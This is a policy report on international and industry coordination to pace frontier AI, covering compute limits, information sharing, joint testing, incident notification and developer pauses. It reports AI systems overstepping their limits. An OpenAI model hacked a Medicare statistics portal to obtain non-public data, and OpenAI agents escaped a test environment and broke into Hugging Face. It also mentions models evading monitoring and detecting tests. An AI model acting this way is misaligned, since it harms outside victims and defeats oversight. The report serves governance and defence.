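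The example leaves out several factors, most of which would shorten the time the outsider needs. The outsider's compute will probably grow. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An outsider whose training budget grew at that rate would need 1.9 years with g = 3, and 1.4 with g = 6. Its compute could also jump, as in the case Finke considers of a country that suddenly acquires enough chips for a run at the limit and only has to house them. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one would take twelve.

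An outsider could need more or less than 3.6 years, depending on how much it learns from the members. One that distils the members' models gains more than it would from general algorithmic progress, and IFP cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. But the estimates of g come from years in which the leading developers were experimenting at full scale and publishing some of the results. If an agreement restricted both, an outsider working alone might improve more slowly than threefold a year and need longer.

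An outsider that obtained the members' model weights, through theft or publication, would gain their existing capability almost immediately, along with a better starting point for going further. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train, according to Barnett, but it can then run on only a few.

Rearranging the same formula shows which countries and firms a coalition can safely leave out. If a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has to hold for T years, the coalition can leave out only those able to use no more than 5 × 10²⁶ / gᵀ FLOP at the start.

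| Years the limit must hold | Largest tolerable outsider, g = 3 | Largest tolerable outsider, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 5 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| 10 | 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

DeepSeek used about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, released in December 2024. Even at the slower rate, a five-year limit would therefore have to include every country with a company able to repeat that training run. A single modern chip can perform the ten-year figure at g = 3 in about eight months. Nobody knows whether algorithms can keep improving at a constant rate for ten years, and methods that work at large scale may not help when training on a single chip. Still, the table shows that who must take part depends heavily on how long the limit has to last. A one-year pause could rely on the United States and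 China, while a ten-year limit would need nearly every government to take part, along with continuing control of research.

### Whether the chance to restrain AI is closing

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of more capable AI. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, he argues that governments are becoming less able to halt this development later if they conclude that the risk is unacceptable. He does not ask them to halt it now.

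The argument depends on training a model being easier to control than running it. Governments can find and monitor the large clusters that training requires. Once a dangerous model exists, they have to control every small cluster that could run it, and they cannot reliably confirm that its developer has deleted it. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips.

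Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse:

- continued progress in algorithms
- new methods that need far less training compute
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of a model that can survive and copy itself without human help

Six others would be hard to reverse, including the spread of chips beyond what can be tracked and society's growing dependence on AI. The remaining four, such as corporate lobbying and governments' refusal to accept inspections, are reversible.

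He cites four trends as evidence that the window is closing. Chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales. Researchers are publishing better methods of *distributed training*, which splits one training run across many small sites. Companies are trying to automate AI R&D, which would make restrictions on human researchers less useful. Models are also becoming more capable, so one that cannot be safely run or verifiably deleted may soon exist.

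Barnett does not say what would refute the argument, but some findings would count against it. The first would be that chips are becoming easier to oversee, and there is some evidence of this. The five largest owners held 63% of AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Barnett answers that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than the share, and estimates of smuggling support him. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 145,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation, and Epoch's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China is more than four times that number. Whoever holds the smuggled chips would still have to gather enough of them in one place or train across many sites.

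The argument would also be weaker if algorithmic progress slowed, or if that progress turned out to require experiments on large clusters that governments can monitor. Nobody yet has a working method for proving that a developer has deleted a model, but such a method would move one of the "almost impossible" entries into a less alarming category.

Political will could matter too. Barnett expects restraint to become harder as dependence on AI grows and AI companies get richer, but accidents could make it more popular. IFP reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing. Governments may lose technical options while becoming more willing to use those that remain, and *The Closing Window* does not explain how to weigh these two effects.

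Another weakness is that Barnett does not identify a point of no return. He says that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and concludes that governments should act early. This argument is reasonable for measures that impose little burden, such as finding out where the chips are, but weaker for more burdensome ones, because a government that acts early will never learn whether it needed to. Some of his measures also burden other countries more than the United States. He would discourage the sale of chips to small buyers and have those buyers rent computing from large data centres, which would leave many governments dependent on foreign companies.

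### What middle powers can bring or withhold

Middle powers (countries other than the United States and China with some influence in AI) have little frontier computing of their own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan played only marginal roles. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 Europe will own about 5% of the world's AI compute, China 15%, and other countries outside the United States 11%. In the short term, most middle powers could stay out of a limit on training without undermining it. But 5% of a much larger total may be enough for a dangerous training run, so they would eventually have to join.

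The chip-producing states matter more than their share of compute suggests. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan can slow an outsider's growth by withholding chips, machines, memory or materials, and they can weaken a limit by continuing to sell. Immersion lithography equipment, a generation older than ASML's most advanced machines, is a current example. IFP calls it the most significant chokepoint in making AI chips and complains that no rule yet keeps it out of China as a whole. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would require the administration to negotiate such a ban with allied governments or impose controls alone. These states can therefore influence an agreement, but heavy pressure from Washington can limit their choices.

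Withholding supplies also works slowly, because it affects the chips a country will have in two or three years, not those already installed. Taiwan is a further problem, because Beijing claims the island as its territory and would be unlikely to accept it as a separate party to a treaty. An agreement that depended on TSMC's records would probably need an arrangement through the company or Washington.

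Countries that host data centres or handle the trade in chips can open or close gaps in an agreement to limit AI development. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. Customs enforcement in a country like Malaysia could therefore matter as much as a larger economy's participation, particularly if the agreement relied on tracking chips.

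Some middle powers can also contribute expertise. The British institute helped test Kimi K3, which shows that a country can help judge frontier models without building them. IFP wants countries with such institutes to work together on verification. A result checked by several governments may also persuade the Chinese government more readily than one from the United States alone.

### Whether two powers can decide for everyone

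Epoch estimates that the United States and China hold about 82% of the AI compute added since 2022, and every developer near the frontier depends on one or the other. The argument for a deal between these two powers is that two governments can agree faster than 190, which matters if time to reach a deal is running out. Barnett expects each power to bring in its allies. He warns that this will become harder if AI development spreads to more countries, or if fewer countries align with either side.

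The objection to a deal between two countries is that it lacks legitimacy for everyone else. An AI catastrophe would harm countries that had no say in the level of risk, and a cap would delay medicines and economic growth for people whose governments never agreed to it. The deal could also preserve the lead of the two countries that wrote it. Finke starts from an agreement among NATO members and China, and expects the signatories to press other states to join by arguing that the danger is to all of humanity. Those states might reasonably ask why they were not consulted, since the danger affects them too.

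The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 met the same objection. It allowed five states to keep their nuclear weapons and asked all others not to acquire them. India called this discriminatory, refused to sign, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Most countries eventually joined, so an unequal treaty can attract wide support. But the treaty also promised them help with civilian nuclear power and committed the five nuclear states to negotiate on disarmament.

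The legitimacy a limit needs depends partly on how long it lasts. The United States and China could probably maintain a one-year pause without asking anyone else, provided they kept their model weights secure. For a limit of five years or more, they would need other governments to police data centres, report chip sales and turn away developers who want to train models there. Governments that think the deal exists to benefit two rich rivals are unlikely to do this well, even if trade measures persuade them to sign.

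## Choosing what information to share between rivals

Governments that distrust each other can still exchange information, as long as the information does not help the other side to overtake or harm them. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet detonation would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons they protected.

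*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, compares the risks of sharing different kinds of safety research. It gives four reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology. A danger may be too large for one state to manage, or the leading state may gain by giving a safety measure away. Rivals may also want to make each other's behaviour more predictable. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, using sensors of an agreed resolution. And some projects, such as the International Space Station, cost more than any single country wants to pay.

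### Sorting research by what it gives away

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of sharing information. An exchange could advance the most capable AI in the world or help a rival catch up with the leader. It could expose secrets outside AI, such as the weak points of a power grid that researchers study to estimate the damage an AI cyberattack could do. It could also give the other party an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The table combines the first two risks and applies the framework to four areas of research.

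| Area | Advancing capabilities | Exposing secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely in most cases | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security systems | A hidden backdoor could let a party fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practice | Minimal, since they record shared knowledge | Small if the text stays general | No direct opening, but states may bend standards to their own advantage |
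| Shared infrastructure | Software and computing power can serve other research | May reveal existing national systems | Misuse of shared computing, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance also improve it | High for cyber and weapons tests | Joint tests may require access to models and systems |

Bucknall and colleagues judge the first two areas, verification and protocols, easier for rivals to cooperate on than the last two. Verification research mostly produces ways to confirm claims that one party has already made. A method for proving how much compute went into a training run, for example, doesn't help anyone train a better model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make it harder to keep a backdoor hidden. Protocols include developers' safety frameworks and a common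 definition of an AI incident. They carry little risk because they contain what all parties already know.

This ranking rests on expert judgement and compares only risks, since Bucknall and colleagues did not set out to measure benefits. Protocols rank as low-risk partly because they contain little that is new, so the safest exchange may also be one of the least useful. The areas are also broad, and risk varies within them. Evaluation includes ways of keeping test questions out of a model's training data, which two governments can safely compare, but it also includes techniques for getting the most out of a model, which they would be less willing to share. The instruction to "think step by step" began as one such technique and significantly improved performance on many tasks.

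A government can often share sensitive information by removing some of the detail, much as the Open Skies members limited the resolution of their sensors. For example, it could report that a model tried to switch off its monitoring in 3 of 100 test runs, but withhold the prompts and the training method. The rival would learn what to look for in its own models, but it couldn't repeat the test and would have to take the result on trust.

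The framework leaves out a danger found in the race models. Late in a decisive race, close rivals may cut their precautions once they learn how close they are. Sharing test scores that show how capable each side's AI models are could therefore do harm even if the scores contain no technical secrets. In that situation, rivals would do better to exchange results about safeguards but not capabilities.

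### Whether sharing safety research speeds up AI

The most common objection to sharing safety research is that much of it also makes AI more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This makes models more useful as well as less likely to produce harmful answers. A government that shared the next technique of this kind might help its rival build a better product.

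A government that is ahead in AI worries that sharing information will shrink its lead. It can protect that lead by choosing subjects such as verification, where it gives away little, and it loses nothing by discussing research that is already public. Rivals already share much of this research. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers.

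Choosing what to share only partly addresses the worry of someone who fears very capable AI no matter who builds it, because a technique that advances capabilities does so as soon as its inventors use it themselves. Bucknall and colleagues accept that this could be a reason not to do some research at all, even alone.

Sharing can still make matters worse by encouraging the recipient to take more risks. Suppose a shared technique cuts by a third the chance that a risky deployment ends in disaster. The total danger would still rise if the recipient responded with more than 1.5 times as many such deployments. Nobody has measured the reduction in risk or the increase in deployments for a real technique. But a monitoring method that costs money and adds nothing to the product is unlikely to increase deployments by half, whereas a method that makes a model much more useful could easily do so.

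### Joint testing

The international network of AI safety institutes has the most experience of testing models jointly. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so the network's exercises show how well friendly governments can compare results but are only weak evidence of how well rivals could.

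The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first exercise in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the US developer Meta, on its academic knowledge, its answers in several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising a text. Small differences in how the institutes set up the tests changed the scores.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, with institutes and government offices from six other members. The participants put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The tests used ten languages, including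 English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into ignoring its rules).

The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The participants also had a language model judge the answers, and when they compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers, its reliability varied in the same way. They concluded that test designers need translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for the people who mark the answers. A government that tests only in English could therefore overestimate how safe a model is for its own citizens. Rivals could usefully share results like these, since a Chinese institute is better placed than an American one to find faults in a model's Mandarin safeguards.

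The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the same Australian department, lists its subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on how the models scored. This was sensible because an agent's results depend heavily on which tools it has and how many attempts it gets.

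American participation has been uneven. The United States helped to lead the first exercise but is not among the nine participants that the AI Security Institute names in the third. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that Britain would coordinate it and presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. Dropping "safety" from the name probably also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, and the United States was still a member when the network met in Seoul in 2026.

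Rivals could copy parts of this. An American and a Chinese institute could separately test the same open-weight model on a harmless subject, then compare their methods. They could also use the same software. The first exercise ran partly on *Inspect*, a British testing platform, and *Project Moonshot*, a Singaporean one unrelated to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Each government could then run its cyber and weapons tests at home on the shared platform. Testing each other's unreleased models would be much harder, because the testers would need access to systems that their owners regard as strategic assets.

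### Shared scientific assessment

Governments can also ask scientists to establish what is known. The main effort of this kind is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The EU, the UN and 30 countries, including the United States and China, participated in the interim version, which appeared in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

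Bengio leads a team of independent experts, more than 100 for the 2026 edition, who review published research. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary line by line. Bengio's method is faster and leaves less room for political bargaining, but taking part does not commit a government to the findings.

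The 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations. Its writers agreed that models had improved quickly at mathematics, programming and working autonomously, but still failed at some simple tasks. They also agreed that testing before release had become less reliable, partly because some models can tell when they are being tested. They noted that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

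The International AI Safety Report 2026 contains no agreed view on how likely people are to lose control of AI, which some experts consider implausible and others a serious prospect. It also leaves open how many jobs AI will replace, whether AI helps cyber attackers more than defenders, and how fast it will progress by 2030. The case for a coordinated limit largely depends on these questions. Rivals can use a shared assessment to identify which evidence would settle a dispute, but in early 2026 it could not give them a common estimate of the danger. China backed the 2026 edition, but the United States, which had backed the previous one, did not.

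Official documents suggest that American and Chinese views on AI are closer than the two countries' diplomacy implies. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents. They left out international declarations to see what each country tells its own public. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong agreement on the need for users to know how a system works. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from an executive order by President Biden that Trump later cancelled. The overlap is therefore a reasonable guide to which subjects to raise first, but weaker evidence of what the present US government would accept.

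### What an incident notice must contain

If a foreign AI agent has just entered someone's computers, an annual review comes too late to help them. The best precedent for a rapid warning comes from nuclear power. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. A Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. That September, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and it came into force a month later.

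The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state to report any accident that could spread dangerous radiation to another country. The state must give the time, location and nature of the accident and any other data needed to assess the situation. It must notify the agency and the states that may be affected, which it can contact directly or through the agency. It must do this "forthwith", but the convention sets no number of hours. The requirement covers civilian activities such as running reactors, transporting fuel and storing waste, and states may choose to report other nuclear accidents. Each state must also name a contact who is available at all times.

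The convention works partly because radiation is hard to hide. An AI agent leaves traces only in computer logs, which the victim may never examine, so a government or developer that keeps quiet has a better chance of getting away with it. A notice about an AI agent should cover at least

- when the activity began, and whether it has stopped
- which systems the agent reached, and how it got in
- what it read, copied or changed
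- what evidence shows that nobody ordered it
- what the sender does not yet know, and when the next update will come
- whom to call, at any hour

The information shared about an incident should depend on who receives it. The victim needs to know the exact weakness the agent used, but telling everyone before the victim has fixed it would help attackers. Other governments mainly need to know how the agent behaved, so that they can check their own systems. No recipient needs the model's weights or training method. Bucknall and colleagues likewise recommend deciding in advance who receives which information and how serious an incident must be to require a report.

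The nuclear convention makes states responsible for reporting accidents, since they license and often own the reactors. AI incidents usually start inside companies, and a government can pass on only what its developers tell it. An incident channel such as the one Trump and Xi agreed on therefore depends on each country requiring its developers to report incidents to the government. Developers share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but this doesn't replace reporting to governments, because the victim may be outside the industry, such as a hospital or a foreign ministry. A developer can reach the victim faster by writing to it directly, if someone there reads the message and believes it.

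### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was experimental and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It could not easily find the answer in published statistics. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It found a way to run its own instructions on the portal's server without an account or password, and it opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

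Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June to 10 September, but it uses the American date for the break-in and the Australian date for the email. In Australian time the break-in happened early on 19 June, so the delay was 83 days. Government emails that a minister released in November show what happened during the delay. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

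| Stage | Time taken | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record (12 August) | 54 days | Monitoring agents as they work |
| Internal record to email (10 September) | 29 days | A deadline for the first notice |
| Email to staff noticing it (11 September) | 1.5 days | A contact on duty at all hours |
| Staff noticing it to portal going offline (15 September) | 4 days | A direct line to OpenAI's security team |
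| Portal going offline to Prime Minister's office hearing (19 September) | 4 days | A rule on whom to tell within government |

A duty to notify the victim within 72 hours of discovery would have required OpenAI to send the email by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A 24-hour limit would have made it 28 days earlier. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, nearly two thirds of the delay, because OpenAI did not yet know what its model had done. A notification duty therefore needs to be combined with a duty to monitor. OpenAI says its present systems would have detected the activity and alerted staff at once, but outsiders have no other evidence of this.

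ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the 29 days by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's policy on publishing incidents, issued six days after the email, also puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track". Caution makes sense before telling the public about a weakness that others could exploit, but it is a poor reason to delay telling the victim. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the break-in. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said that the usual time between finding a weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, which would make even 72 hours a long delay.

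The email had other faults. OpenAI sent it to an address for public reports of security problems, which also received hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and eight days later officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister. But according to IT-Online, OpenAI's public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. First notices will often contain such mistakes, so a sender should mark what it has not confirmed and keep sending corrections. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learnt it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

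Australia plans to make early notice compulsory. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", under legislation due in 2027. The government has not yet set the reporting deadline. Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This protection matters because a company that expects punishment either way has a reason to stay silent. A national law works best on companies that want to do business in the country. OpenAI does not offer its products in China, so a similar Chinese law would have much less influence over it, and Beijing would depend on Washington to tell it about incidents.

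### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI discovered the Australian breach only because the victim of an earlier incident raised the alarm. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a US company whose website developers worldwide use to publish and download AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then began searching its earlier tests for other victims. METR, which evaluates frontier models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

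A duty to report incidents on discovery would have added little here, since Hugging Face already knew it had been attacked. It had no way to find out who was responsible. An arrangement for incidents should let a victim ask every major developer whether an attack came from one of its systems, and require the developers to search their logs and answer quickly. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents. If the target had been in China, the US and Chinese governments would have waited just as long to rule out a deliberate attack.

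There were also more people to inform than in Australia. Developers in many countries rely on files from Hugging Face, so they needed to know whether the intruders had altered anything. Other organisations needed to know that agents under test could escape and attack outside systems, because they might have been attacked too. Four Australian agencies were in that position in July, and none of them heard from OpenAI until September.

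## Agreements among AI developers

Developers can agree on many things among themselves while governments are still negotiating. They can commit, by contract or public promise, to exchange warnings, run the same tests, admit the same auditors and slow down one at a time. They cannot bind a rival that stays out, inspect it against its will or stop it from buying chips. Competition law also restricts what they may promise one another, especially promises to hold back products together.

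### Exchanging warnings

The main channel for agreements among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers set up in July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). xAI is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer.

All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and its *Progress Update* describe three kinds of information that it covers:

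- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and clues to who is behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as skill at cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, or acting without human direction

Members share information voluntarily, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement's full text is not public, as a commenter observed in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member that withholds information breaks any rule. The Forum reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) still wanted clearer frameworks and protections to encourage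 sharing.

Members share information most readily when withholding it would lose them money. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum to exchange methods for detecting Chinese distillation of their models, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in the commentary *AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*. A company whose own agents have broken into someone's computers has an incentive to stay silent, because warning rivals would mean admitting the break-in.

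### Publishing the same promises

Companies can also make parallel commitments, in which each announces what it will do without signing a contract with the others. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai. Four more joined later, including Nvidia and the Chinese developer MiniMax. Each framework was to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

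In early 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published policies of this kind, out of 20 signatories. The policies varied in quality. xAI had a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Before the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the commitments but argued that governments needed to enforce the transparency of the plans. Some governments now do this. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Tam describes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Comparable federal bills had not become law by late November.

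In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed separate commitments drafted by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised safety teams, testing before release, data protection and more transparency. These subjects overlap with those of the Seoul commitments, but the companies did not promise to name a level of risk at which they would stop.

The promise to stop development is the hardest to keep, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. In February 2026, Anthropic revised a policy that had committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported at the time that, under the revised policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That exception removes the commitment in a close race, when the incentive to cut precautions is strongest.

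### A pause that spreads from one developer to the rest

A developer would find it easier to stop if its rivals stopped too. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a way to arrange this:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
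4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put suitable precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Requiring all developers to pause when any one of them fails a safety test removes most of the competitive disadvantage of finding a danger and admitting it, but it also means that a false alarm delays everyone. Suppose each of five developers fails a test twice a year and every failure leads to a four-week pause. A developer that stops only for its own failures loses eight weeks a year. If everyone stops for everyone's failures, and the pauses never overlap, each loses 40. The pause therefore has to cover only work related to the capability that triggered it, and the parties have to agree in advance on what counts as related.

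A developer that tests its models poorly also gains, since it never triggers a pause of its own. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme that deal with such behaviour differently. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. In the third, one auditor tests everyone's models, so no developer can avoid a pause by choosing an easy test. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pauses. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but name antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

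### Calls for pacing in 2026

In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support international work on pacing tools. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

Two months later Dario Amodei took up the idea. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for a change of pace: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

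1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check that it follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
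3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could black out sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argues that the first step is a credible signal of Anthropic's intentions because the company has to spend money and give up some secrecy, whereas the other two steps also restrict its competitors.

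Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers but would not prevent an accident inside a developer's own test environment, where the Hugging Face attack began.

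Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded without endorsing the plan. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that he argued developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. This argument is reasonable for faults that customers notice, but weaker for harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, who could not protect themselves by refusing to buy the product.

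On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a board committee that reviews the audits and enforces repairs. The companies also agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. It brings Meta and xAI closer to the first of Amodei's steps but does not oblige anyone to slow down.

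### What the companies actually paused

OpenAI described its summer pause in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Information about the later pauses comes from Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Announced | Developer | What it paused |
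|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training by trial and reward, for two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments, the latter for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models |
| November | Anthropic | The main training phase of its next model, for at least six weeks |

Each company decided for itself when to pause, what to pause and for how long. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, this amounts to the second step, in which a developer pauses, without the third, in which other developers pause too. Anthropic's delay did not follow a failed test, and Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. He moved the start of training from November to January to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and may postpone it again.

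The pauses still allowed new products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Amodei then put further frontier releases on hold until Anthropic could better detect misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, points out that Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

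Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, reported that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the original commitment excellent but thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a much longer wait.

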